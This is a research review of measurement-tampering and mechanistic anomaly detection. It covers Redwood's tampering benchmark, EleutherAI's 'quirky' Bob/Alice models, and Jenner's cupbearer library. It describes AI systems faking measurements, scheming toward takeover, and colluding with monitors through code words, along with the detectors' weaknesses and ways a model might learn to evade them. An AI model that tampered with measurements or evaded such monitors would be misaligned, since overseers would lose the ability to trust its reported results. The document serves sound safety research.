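In one fake positive, a patent text about Stirling engines fails the last condition because it contains no example. All three measurements are still positive, but for the wrong reasons. The text's technical tone triggers "hopeful and happy anticipation", its scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers a reference to an action film.

In the fourth dataset, the task is to determine whether a Python function is correct, and the measurements are the results of its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first is a fake positive if its only tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, because it passes both. The trusted set contains only functions of four lines or fewer, and Redwood removed any that were wrong but passed some tests. This dataset comes closest to a problem that developers already face,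 but the model sees the tests along with the function, which Redwood concedes is very unrealistic.

### From a predictor to a detector

For each dataset, Redwood took the smallest language model that could predict the measurements well. It attached probes (simple classifiers that read the model's activations) and trained the model and probes together. One output predicts whether all the measurements are positive, and others predict the individual measurements.

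Redwood uses two simple detectors as baselines. The first is a model trained only on the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements are positive. It works if the model learns to recognise a good outcome, but learning to recognise positive measurements would fit the trusted set equally well. The second is the measurement predictor itself, which may be less confident that the measurements will be positive when they depend on tampering.

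Redwood compared these baselines with five other techniques:

- The trusted-set probe is a new probe on the measurement predictor. Redwood keeps the predictor's weights fixed and trains the probe on trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive.
- The evidence-of-tampering probe learns to separate trusted examples, which contain no tampering, from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree, which probably do. Training leaves out all other examples. Redwood then applies the probe to examples whose measurements are all positive, and hopes that it recognises successful tampering as well.
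- The dirtiness probe learns to separate trusted from untrusted examples when all the measurements are positive. Real and fake positives both count as untrusted in training, but the fakes may look less like the trusted examples, so the probe may be more confident about them.
- Probing after concept erasure (PACE) first finds the difference between the predictor's average activations on untrusted examples with all measurements positive and on those with at least one negative. It removes this direction from the activations, so that a simple probe can no longer use it to read off whether the measurements are positive. A probe that Redwood then trains on the trusted set may have to rely on the outcome instead.
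- Exclusion fine-tuning (EFT) trains the whole model to predict individual measurements on all the data. But it trains the model to predict whether all of them are positive only on trusted examples and on untrusted ones with at least one negative measurement. The model then has less opportunity to connect signs of tampering with a fully positive result.

Redwood also trained a probe on the true outcomes in the untrusted data to estimate the best achievable score. Developers could not use this probe in practice because they would not have these labels.

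### How well the detectors worked

The table reports two kinds of AUROC score. The third column shows how well each model predicts individual measurements, and the fourth shows how well a detector separates real from fake positives.

| Dataset | Model and parameters | AUROC for predicting measurements | Techniques that beat the baselines | Gap to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen, 350 million | 0.97 | Four of the five, including the evidence probe (0.93), dirtiness probe (0.91) and EFT (0.89) | Conflicting accounts |
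| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.92 | Evidence probe (best), dirtiness probe and PACE | Large; the ceiling is nearly perfect |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.84 | Evidence probe (best) and dirtiness probe | Clear |
| Function correctness | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.77 | None | Large |

Roger and colleagues write in their results section that no technique comes close to the ceiling on diamonds, but four do in their summary table. In their discussion, they also count stories as a near match, although even the best technique falls well short of the ceiling in both the results section and the table. The firmest conclusion is that several techniques improved on the baselines for diamonds and stories, but none did on all four datasets.

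On the stories, the trusted-set probe scored well below 0.5. It had learned something that separates successes from failures in the trusted set but tends to get them backwards on untrusted stories. This is a practical example of a danger ARC had described in the ELK report.

The poor results on function correctness may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model lacked the information a detector would need. The model was not good at predicting test results, and even the probe with access to the true outcomes did badly.

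Redwood also showed that an overseer could choose a threshold on the diamond data without knowing the outcomes. It modelled the detector's scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for real and one for fake positives, and set the threshold to miss 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe missed 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. Redwood expects this to be harder on real data, where different kinds of tampering may produce several clusters of scores.

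### Reasons for caution about the scores

The diamond scores may partly reflect how Redwood generated the programs. In one test, the researchers replaced Python keywords, symbols and common words with random letters. The detectors performed about as well as before, which suggests that they rely mostly on patterns in the data rather than on the model's knowledge of Python. But they also worked about as well on programs built from action templates that Redwood had left out of training, so they had learned more than a list of known tricks, although the same people wrote the new ones.

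EFT's score of 0.89 gives little support to the theory behind it. Redwood had hoped that training on individual measurements in all the data would help the model use the same calculation of the outcome for trusted and untrusted examples. But when the researchers stopped training on individual measurements for untrusted examples whose measurements were all positive, the score was 0.90. They concluded that their explanation probably did not account for EFT's success.

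The best technique, the evidence probe, failed on a variant of the stories in which Redwood added a passage stating whether the auditor's findings would disagree and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. The probe could learn to detect whether an overseer would find evidence of tampering, rather than whether tampering took place, and successful tampering leaves no evidence for the overseer to find. Training a whole model afresh on the same task worked much better on this variant, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

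Redwood also used the true outcomes to choose which techniques to feature in the paper's main text. This did not affect the detectors' training, but it may make the featured techniques look somewhat better than they would on a new problem.

### Why several measurements help

The detectors try to exploit the way that several measurements of one outcome depend on each other. Redwood draws two ideas from this.

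The first is that failed tampering may leave evidence. If an AI system hacks only one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. An accurate predictor may represent failed and successful tampering in similar ways, so a probe trained on the failures may also catch the successes. The evidence probe relies on this assumption.

The second idea, which follows ARC's proposal for a camera and a pressure plate, is that faked measurements agree for a different reason than genuine ones. Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant called Rob, who understands only how the predictor works on the trusted set. Rob follows the predictor's calculation of the first measurement and tries to deduce the others. On a real positive, he recognises the step that calculates whether the diamond is there, so he expects the other measurements to be positive too. On a fake positive, the first measurement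 comes out positive in a way he doesn't recognise, so he can't tell what the others will be.

Rob stands for an algorithm that does not yet exist, though Redwood suggested that heuristic arguments might provide one. EFT is a much simpler attempt at the same idea. Both depend on the predictor calculating the outcome once and using the result for every measurement. If the predictor calculates the outcome in an entirely different way on untrusted cases, there is no familiar step for Rob to detect.

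The datasets differ in how well they fit these ideas. In the diamond and story datasets, innocent actions rarely or never make the measurements disagree. In the text dataset, measurements can disagree by chance, and in the code dataset, an honest programming mistake often makes a function pass some tests and fail others. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence of tampering in these two datasets, where the techniques did worst. Redwood could not tell whether these failures showed a real weakness in the techniques or only that the datasets were poor models of tampering.

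This makes Redwood's problem much narrower than ARC's. ARC's detector was meant to catch even a model's first defection, but the evidence probe needs examples where tampering partly failed. A capable system may produce few of them. Redwood suggested that people could write such examples, or that developers could train a model with weaker penalties for inconsistent measurements and collect its failures in a safer environment.

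Tampering by outsiders creates another difficulty. If thieves try to hack the cameras and the AI system stops them, the predictor may still represent a likely attack, just as it would if the attack had succeeded. A detector based on signs of attempted tampering could then penalize the system for protecting the measurements.

### Redwood's case for the narrower problem

Roger and colleagues regard measurement tampering as the part of ELK with "the best product of tractability and importance". They think the two ideas above make it tractable, although they call this view speculative. They think it is important because people can judge many tasks by concrete, short-term results if they can trust the measurements.

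Their example is an AI system that runs a power plant. It might buy electricity and resell it without generating any, or hack the meters. Overseers could catch the resale by measuring enough of what the plant does, and a tampering detector would catch the hacking. Developers would use the detector to penalise tampering during training. For actions too dangerous to try, they could use the predictor to forecast the measurements and check that forecast for tampering.

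The argument does not cover every task. If AI systems do alignment research and people can recognise good work only once somebody has a complete solution, there are no short-term results to measure. A detector could also fail when failure would do the most harm, for example if the predictor colludes with a system that is trying to seize power.

Redwood acknowledges that simply asking a language model whether tampering has occurred would work on at least some of its datasets, since GPT-4 supplied the true outcomes for the stories. But it expects this method to fail when a model understands a situation better than people do. Because the model learned from human writing, it may answer with what people would believe. Redwood trained smaller models to predict measurements because this is a closer analogy to that situation.

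Later in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Redwood's *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argued that detecting tampering was an easier case of this problem. A weak supervisor can generally make honest mistakes of any kind, but in Redwood's version the measurements are good enough to judge the outcome unless somebody tampers with them, so the detector has only one kind of error to find.

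OpenAI had found that training a strong model to be confident, as well as to match the weak labels, sometimes improved its accuracy. Redwood doubted that this would be enough, because if a model represents what people think more prominently than what is true, training it to be confident may lead it to report what people think. Tampering offers more specific clues, namely failed tampering attempts and the reasons that measurements agree. Redwood therefore thought a reliable technique was substantially more likely to exist for detecting tampering than for the general problem, but conceded that solving the general problem would be more valuable.

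### Objections and replies

One reviewer, a researcher who had used the benchmark, welcomed it as a common test for methods from different fields but found some of the tasks especially convoluted. The reviewer also thought the line between tampering and other ways of gaming a reward was too unclear. Roger and colleagues classify tampering as an exploit of a badly specified reward if developers define the reward by whether a diamond appears to be present, and as an attack on the reward process if they define it by whether the diamond is actually present. The reviewer asked what, in that case, distinguishes tampering.

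Redwood's definition gives a partial answer by reserving the term for cases in which the measurements are too robust to fail together by chance, so someone must have interfered with them deliberately. This excludes the function that doubles a number and happens to pass its tests, which suggests that the function dataset tests for a different problem. In its discussion of weak-to-strong generalization, Redwood admitted that it had no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has the right structure.

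The reviewer also doubted that anyone can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want advanced AI systems to do. This challenges Redwood's claim that the work is important more than it challenges the experiments, because even a perfect tampering detector is of little use if the measurements are inadequate without tampering.

Another critic warned that if tampering earns the highest reward and developers penalise whatever the detector recognises during training, the model may learn behaviour that has most of the same effects but that the detector narrowly misses. Such training would also discourage the model from representing tampering and honest success as clearly different things. A defender of Redwood's approach replied that the two probably differ clearly enough inside the model for a fixed detector to separate them, and that human raters could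 judge borderline cases from a large set of measurements. The critic accepted that this might work where people can oversee the system effectively, but expected developers to want AI systems for tasks that people cannot oversee effectively.

The benchmark cannot settle this disagreement because its examples are fixed and no model had an incentive to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues recommended experiments in which a model learns to tamper through reinforcement learning and developers try to train the behaviour away. Success would mean producing a model that does the task well without tampering, which is the ultimate purpose of the detectors.

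### Later use of the benchmark

Redwood released its datasets and code, including a notebook that runs the evidence probe on one dataset. An outside user later published a measurement predictor for the diamond programs so that others could replicate the results or try new methods. Redwood moved on to AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to subvert them.

Other researchers were slow to take up the benchmark. The paper had only two citations when the reviewer assessed it. The reviewer thought that simpler datasets, a formal definition of tampering and a submission to a machine learning conference would probably have helped. The reviewer also planned to include results on the benchmark in a forthcoming paper. EleutherAI built its own test models.

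## 2023 to 2025: EleutherAI tests detectors on models trained to make errors

Redwood used its detectors on a model that predicted the effects of tampering described in a text. EleutherAI instead trained models to change their own behaviour in response to a cue, which gives a detector an internal change to look for. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) introduced these "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when the name Bob is in the prompt and otherwise answer as accurately as they can. Detection looked almost perfect in this first study, but became much less reliable as EleutherAI made the tests harder and tried a second model.

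### Alice and Bob

The first quirky models judge addition problems. Each prompt contains an equation and a name, and the model answers true or false. When the name is Alice, the model should judge whether the equation is correct. When the name is Bob, the model learns to act as if the first digit of every sum were one higher. Since 3 + 29 is 32, the model should accept "3 + 29 = 32" only for Alice and "3 + 29 = 42" only for Bob.

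Mallen and Belrose made sure that reversing the model's answers for Bob would not recover the truth. When an equation gives a sum that is wrong for both Alice and Bob, such as 57, the model should answer "false" for both names.

They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, using LoRA, which makes only a small adjustment to the weights. Using three styles of prompt with each model gave 24 quirky models. They also divided the problems by difficulty. In an easy problem the shorter number has at most two digits, and in a hard one it has at least four. This split imitates a situation where overseers can check simple cases but have to rely on the model for complicated ones.

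The researchers first tested whether a probe could recover the correct answer when the model was answering as Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy problems and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe, which uses only the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, had an AUROC of 0.81. The models' own answers to Alice's hard problems scored 0.89, so the model still contained much of the information about the correct answer when it answered as Bob. Probes recovered this information most reliably from the middle layers. In later layers, they often picked up the answer the model was about to give.

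An anomaly detector has an easier task, because it only has to detect that the model is not working as it does for Alice. Mallen and Belrose built one from the same probes. They trained a probe on every layer using Alice's easy problems, then measured how far the probes' outputs on each new input, taken together, were from their outputs for Alice. Without training on any examples from Bob, the detector separated Bob's hard problems from Alice's with an average AUROC of between 0.98 and 0.996, depending on the type of probe. It did best with probes that generalised unpredictably to Bob's prompts. Mallen and Belrose suggest that such probes disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and that the disagreement itself looks anomalous.

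They acknowledge that their models do not cover a case like the one Filan raised, in which a model always uses the same bad mechanism and that mechanism gives wrong answers only on problems that nobody can check. A detector would have no switch between mechanisms to find in such a model.

### Mahalanobis distance

The measure of distance in this detector is the Mahalanobis distance, which became the standard baseline in EleutherAI's later work. It takes a list of numbers *x* for the new input, the average list *μ* on the trusted set, and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how much each pair varies together:

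*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

With a single number, this is how many standard deviations the input lies from the average. With more than one, it also accounts for how the numbers usually vary together.

Suppose a detector reads two activations. On the trusted set, each has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If *a* and *b* are a new input's activations minus their averages, the formula becomes *D*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36.

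- An input with activations (7, 7) has *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. This gives *D*² = 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4, so the distance is 2.1.
- An input with activations (7, 3) has *a* = 2 and *b* = −2. This gives *D*² = 14.4 / 0.36 = 40, so the distance is 6.3.

On a graph, the two inputs are equally far from the average, and each activation is two standard deviations from its mean. The second input is much more suspicious because one activation is high while the other is low, which almost never happens on the trusted set. A detector can therefore flag an input even when no single activation is extreme. However, it doesn't use any information about what produced the activations or how they affect the output.

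### Harder tests

EleutherAI extended the quirky models to twelve datasets. Five involve arithmetic, and the other seven include the following six.

| Dataset | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's most populous city |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
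| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Positive, if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second sentence has a negation, such as "not" or "never" |

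These rules often give the right answer. For example, Bob is correct about the population of Mumbai, but he bases his answer on the size of India, which is a poor reason. The datasets therefore include cases in which the model reaches the right answer in an unreliable way.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* (2024) reports that the team's original method had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the quirky datasets, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned Bob's behaviour strongly. But the team had also noticed a flaw in the test. Every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising the name.

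The team therefore replaced the two names with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used the other twelve names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. The original method did significantly worse after this change. The researchers had not expected it to matter much, because a good probe ought to ignore the name. Johnston and colleagues later made the same comparison with the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Using more names made detection easier only on modular addition, and made it much harder on many other datasets.

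### Detectors based on attribution patching

In the 2024 update, EleutherAI also tested whether a detector would do better if it examined how the parts of a model affect its answer. EleutherAI measured these effects with attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how the output would change if part of the network behaved differently.

The direct way to measure a component's effect on the answer is to replace its output with another value and see how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component, and attribution patching replaces most of those runs with a calculation. The gradient gives the rate at which the answer changes as a component's output changes, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the components. The estimated effect of a replacement is the change in the component's output multiplied by this rate. If the replacement would lower a component's output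 by 0.5, and the score for "Yes" over "No" rises by 4 for each unit of that output, the replacement should lower the score by about 2.

EleutherAI applied this to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each input, the detector estimated how much replacing a head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". It then scored how unusual each layer's list of effects was. The reasoning was that when Alice and Bob would answer differently, some change inside the model may turn Bob's answer into Alice's, so heads that matter for one name might matter less for the other.

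The team tried several versions of this idea. In one, called probe shift, the detector also estimates how the same replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer. The scoring rules included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how far an input is from its nearest trusted examples with how far those examples are from their own neighbours.

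The plain Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B, an open model. The best attribution patching detector and the best probe shift detector each scored 0.85. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a forum summary of the same work, concludes that none of the new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

Scores varied widely between tasks. On natural language inference, the activation baseline scored 0.57, little better than chance, while attribution patching with the local outlier factor scored 0.93. On sentiment, the same attribution detector scored 0.43, against 0.69 for the baseline. The two kinds of detector evidently responded to different things, but averaging their scores gave 0.84 overall, worse than the baseline alone. The combination kept most of the gain over the baseline on natural language inference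 but did worse than the baseline on sentiment and hemisphere.

A further experiment suggests that the detectors may have monitored the wrong components. EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them, one connection at a time. A connection between two late layers, neither of which involves attention heads, appeared to contribute heavily to switching the model's behaviour on several datasets. Detectors limited to attention heads could not have found it. The experiment cannot serve as a detector because it requires known examples of the anomaly.

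### Why scoring a batch works better

EleutherAI distinguished "online" detectors, which use only the trusted set and score each new input separately, from "offline" detectors, which can also use the whole unlabelled test set before scoring anything in it. The best online detector had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best offline detector had 0.94.

The offline detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set varies by the same amount in every direction. It then measures each input's distance from the trusted average, giving extra weight to directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set does. Erik Jenner suggested the method to the team.

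A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, and Bob's rule moves the activations by 5 in a single direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 45. Bob's shift adds only 25 to that average, so the online detector's AUROC is about 0.65. But if half of a large batch comes from Bob, the variance in that direction is 7.25 instead of 1. An offline detector can find the direction and measure each input along it, which separates Bob's inputs from the normal ones almost perfectly.

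This depends on the anomalies being common and alike. Bob has only one rule for each dataset, and EleutherAI recognised that a batch might help much less if every anomaly were of a new kind. The anomalies in these tests were also common. In the imaginary case, if one input in a thousand came from Bob, the variance would rise only from 1 to 1.025. An offline detector, like Redwood's evidence probe, is therefore little help against a model that defects once.

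Examples in a batch can also vary for reasons unrelated to anomalies. In a middle layer on the population dataset, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's examples from Alice's, but the next one separated Alice's hard examples from her easy ones. EleutherAI thought this second direction might track city size.

### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried its detectors on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels them. On a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer, but it did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such attacks. A detector based on attribution patching did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier, and its score depended little on the layer.

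The forum summary describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect with existing techniques, but this holds only for the standard classifier. The team also did not test whether an attacker who knew about the detector could design images to evade it.

### A second model

EleutherAI had kept Meta's Llama 3.1 8B out of its experiments so it could test its methods on a new model. In its second update, it reported that detection on the arithmetic tasks worked about as well on Llama as on Mistral, but every method did poorly on all the other tasks.

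The following figures from Johnston and colleagues cover detectors that score one input at a time. The averages are across detectors.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 | No |
| NLI | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 | No |
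| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Five arithmetic datasets | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 1.00 | Yes |

Part of the gap arises because Llama did not learn to behave differently for Bob on three datasets, so the detectors had no anomaly to find. The paper's averages for Llama include these datasets. Without them, the average for the Mahalanobis distance on activations rises from 0.74 to 0.86.

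The population dataset is stronger evidence of a weakness in the detectors, because Llama did learn Bob's rule there and the best detector still scored only 0.58, compared with 0.99 on Mistral. The sentiment dataset was difficult for the detectors on both models. EleutherAI called the overall results discouraging, because they suggest that a model can develop "practically important anomalous behaviour" that these methods do not reliably detect.

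SciQ has a separate problem, which affects both models. The answer is "true" for more than 99% of its easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of its hard ones. Alice's correct answers on the hard questions therefore look unlike anything in the trusted set, while Bob's wrong answers of "true" look similar to it. This probably explains why some detectors did far worse than chance on SciQ questions where Alice and Bob disagree. One scored 0.12, which means it nearly always ranked Alice's correct answers as more anomalous than Bob's wrong ones.

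Detectors can also score well for the wrong reason. Mistral barely learned to separate Alice from Bob on modular addition, yet the best detectors scored almost 1.0. If the model answered both kinds of prompt in much the same way, the detectors must have detected some other difference between them, perhaps in how the model represents the two groups of names. Many of those alarms would then be false under MAD's definition.

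### The distance between Alice and Bob

EleutherAI looked for a property of the models that would explain when detection works. The most successful was the distance between the average activations for Alice's prompts and for Bob's, relative to how much the activations vary overall. For layer *i*, the separation is

*Sᵢ* = ‖*μᵢ*(Alice) − *μᵢ*(Bob)‖² / Tr(*Σᵢ*)

The separation is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance of the activations across all the test prompts. A separation of 0.01 means the distance between the averages is a tenth of the typical spread, and 0.1 means it is about a third.

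This separation explained the Mahalanobis detector's performance well, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was again the main exception.

The strength of the quirky behaviour explained less about how well detection worked. EleutherAI measured this strength by how much the model's answers shifted when a question's label changed from Alice to Bob. Larger shifts were associated with better detection on Llama, but the relationship was weaker on Mistral. A model can therefore follow a clearly different rule while its average activations barely change.

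An overseer could not use the separation to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires knowing which examples are anomalous. The best substitute EleutherAI found that doesn't require this knowledge was the variance of the model's output scores, which accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation (R² = 0.21).

### The 2025 paper

Johnston and colleagues brought these experiments together in an April 2025 paper that covers ten of the twelve datasets. It omits the capitals and authors datasets, on which the models in the first update had begun to overfit before they learned Bob's rule. The table gives the average AUROC for the main detectors.

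| What the detector examines | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, whole batch | Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
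| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number of features never active on the trusted set | not reported | 0.74 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance | not reported | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | Probe output | 0.64 | not reported |
| Response to a rephrased question | Size of the change | 0.51 | not reported |

On Mistral, the detectors based on attribution patching and probe shift performed as well as those based on activations, or slightly better. On Llama they performed worse, especially with the Mahalanobis distance. No detector was effective across all models and tasks.

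EleutherAI trained the sparse autoencoder and the normalising flow on activations from the original Llama, before the model learned any quirks. A sparse autoencoder translates activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team hoped that Alice's and Bob's methods would use different features. A normalising flow transforms the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one, which should make unusual inputs easier to recognise. Neither improved on the Mahalanobis distance applied to the raw activations. The flow's scores closely matched the raw ones on each dataset, which surprised the team because the transformation should have changed the distribution a great deal.

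Detectors that use activations seem to draw nearly the same distinctions however they compute the score. Across datasets and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the sparse autoencoder, but only 0.60 with those for attribution patching. In several cases, attribution patching did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed completely, and the reverse was much less common. This is some reason to keep studying attribution patching, although Johnston and colleagues found no combination of detectors that raised average performance.

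Researchers at Anthropic had used a probe similar to the misconception probe to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Johnston and colleagues trained theirs to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, because Bob makes mistakes but has no intention to deceive. Their probe was much less effective on the quirky models than Anthropic's had been on sleeper agents.

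The detectors did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree. The names may again account for some of these scores.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple anomaly detectors may be useful as weak detectors in low-stakes applications. They think high-stakes applications probably require better detectors and better tests. The quirky tasks are simple and the cues are artificial, so scores on them are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work in a real application, where performance could fall to chance. They recommend testing on benchmarks that more closely resemble the intended use.

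They also suggest that detection may get harder as models train on more text, since it worked less well on Llama, the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic researchers had earlier found that larger models made anomalies easier to detect.

None of these detectors contains what ARC would call an explanation of the model's behaviour, and researchers disagree about whether the detectors' failures are evidence against ARC's plan.

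### After the experiments

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, supported Johnston and Belrose with a grant. In its second update, EleutherAI said it was "deprioritising work on MAD for the time being" and might return to the problem if it came up with a compelling and significantly new approach. The 2025 paper suggested further experiments but did not commit the team to running them.

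EleutherAI released its original models, data and code. Its later detectors run on a modified version of cupbearer, a shared software library for this kind of research. Other researchers have continued to use the quirky models. *MechELK* (2026) presents a method for recovering knowledge that a model's answers do not reveal, and one of its three benchmarks pairs 1,200 factual questions with quirky models.

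## 2023 to 2026: university researchers, shared software and new formal questions

EleutherAI adapted a software library from Erik Jenner, a researcher outside ARC, for its later detectors. In 2024 Jenner also restated the problem so that people could work on it without heuristic arguments.

### Interpretability without the labels

In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) keeps ARC's aim but starts from interpretability. He imagines researchers who study the SmartVault predictor only on episodes without tampering. They work out which internal parts matter in those episodes and how each part's value follows from the parts that feed into it, and they ignore the rest of the network. If somebody later puts a screen in front of the camera, an ignored part affects the forecast, and at some step the value the researchers calculate from the parts they understand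 no longer matches the value in the network.

This check needs only a list of the parts and connections that account for the model's behaviour on the trusted set, not the researchers' names for the parts. A computer could in principle find such a list without anybody learning what the parts represent.

Researchers can therefore build and compare detectors now, using any summary of the model's ordinary computation, such as an automatically discovered circuit or a bell curve fitted to the activations. Jenner considers the bell curve rather unprincipled because it ignores how the network computes, but expects it to be a strong baseline. But nobody has defined an "unusual reason", so researchers have to judge by intuition which inputs a detector should flag. Working without a formal definition also means giving up the prospect of a method that keeps working however capable models become, which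 ARC hopes such a definition would provide.

One reader asked what would happen if the model had only learned to predict what the camera shows. The circuit found on the trusted set would then simulate the camera, and it would explain the forecast just as well during a theft. Jenner agreed that he had glossed over this problem. If people can check any case with enough effort, they might build a trusted set so broad that it is practical to flag everything outside it. If the detector has to generalise from easy cases to ones that nobody can check, it needs something more, such as the idea behind Redwood's exclusion fine-tuning.

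Jenner also applies the method to AI systems that monitor each other. Developers might train a monitor to report simulated coups, but it could fail to report a real one if the plotters gave a code word that only an AI system would know. The monitor's report that all is well would look normal, but the code word would be part of the reason for it.

A scheming model raises the problem that Filan put to Xu, because the same goals explain both its good behaviour in training and its later attempt at a takeover. Jenner answers that an explanation must also cover why the model thinks a particular output serves its goals. He hopes a good enough explanation would have to mention whether the model believes it can take over.

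### Choosing stand-ins for the real problem

Nobody has a scheming model to test detectors on, so experiments need stand-ins. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch list twelve projects, several of them about which stand-in to use. Their main example is backdoors. Many researchers had tried to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model, which is hard. A MAD detector has the easier task of deciding whether a given input activates the backdoor. They also mention quirky models, adversarial examples and Redwood's tampering datasets.

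Failure on a stand-in task that may be unsolvable shows little, because even a good detector could fail it. Jenner and colleagues want tasks as hard as Redwood's function correctness dataset, but with strong reasons to think a solution exists. Failure on such a task would count heavily against tampering detection as a whole.

Backdoored and scheming models also differ in how they come to misbehave. Developers train a backdoored model to misbehave when the trigger is present, but a scheming model might misbehave for the first time in deployment. Further training on trusted data often removes a backdoor, but it makes no sense as a defence against a scheming model, because the trusted data are just the ordinary training data. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples and spurious correlations may be better stand-ins for scheming in this respect. A model that relies on a spurious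 correlation uses a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, and fails when it no longer does. They also propose tests on mechanisms that a pretrained model already has, which would avoid inserting one artificially.

A reader proposed another test, in which an optimised string of text makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. The detector would compare this with a question whose correct answer is 170. Someone replying agreed that the two answers seem to have different causes, but pointed out a difficulty when the forced answer is also correct. The model might still be doing some of the arithmetic, and nobody understands these strings well enough to say how much.

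The detectors on the list range from simple statistics to attempts at explanation:

- Sparse autoencoders might supply features in which anomalies are easier to see. EleutherAI later tried this without improving on raw activations.
- A causal abstraction is a simpler model of a network's computation, with parts that correspond to parts of the network. Jenner and colleagues consider this less general than heuristic arguments, but researchers can already use it on large models.
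- A search could look for an explanation that works on the trusted set but fails on the new input, and raise an alarm if it finds one. This resembles Christiano's rule for considering many explanations.
- Some detectors can identify which part of the activations was unusual. Interpretability researchers could then examine that part and decide whether the anomaly is harmful.

Two further projects would test whether a detector is robust. In the first, researchers would attack it directly, for example by fine-tuning a model to evade it. In the second, which resembles one Redwood had recommended, they would use the detector to train a model not to tamper with measurements, then check whether the model stops tampering or only learns to avoid detection.

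Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that any benchmark with known answers may be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that researchers may have no way to find out. They propose using many benchmarks, each posing a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. They also concede that developers may end up using specialised methods, because real applications often provide extra clues, such as failed tampering.

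### The cupbearer library

Jenner and colleagues define a MAD task as a combination of a model, a source of trusted inputs, and a source of unlabelled, untrusted inputs that may be normal or anomalous. The Python library *cupbearer* gives tasks and detectors a common interface, so researchers can run a new detector on the existing tasks or try the existing detectors on a new task. It also has scripts for training and evaluating detectors. Its developers supplied several tasks and detectors as baselines, but described the selection as "currently not that many".

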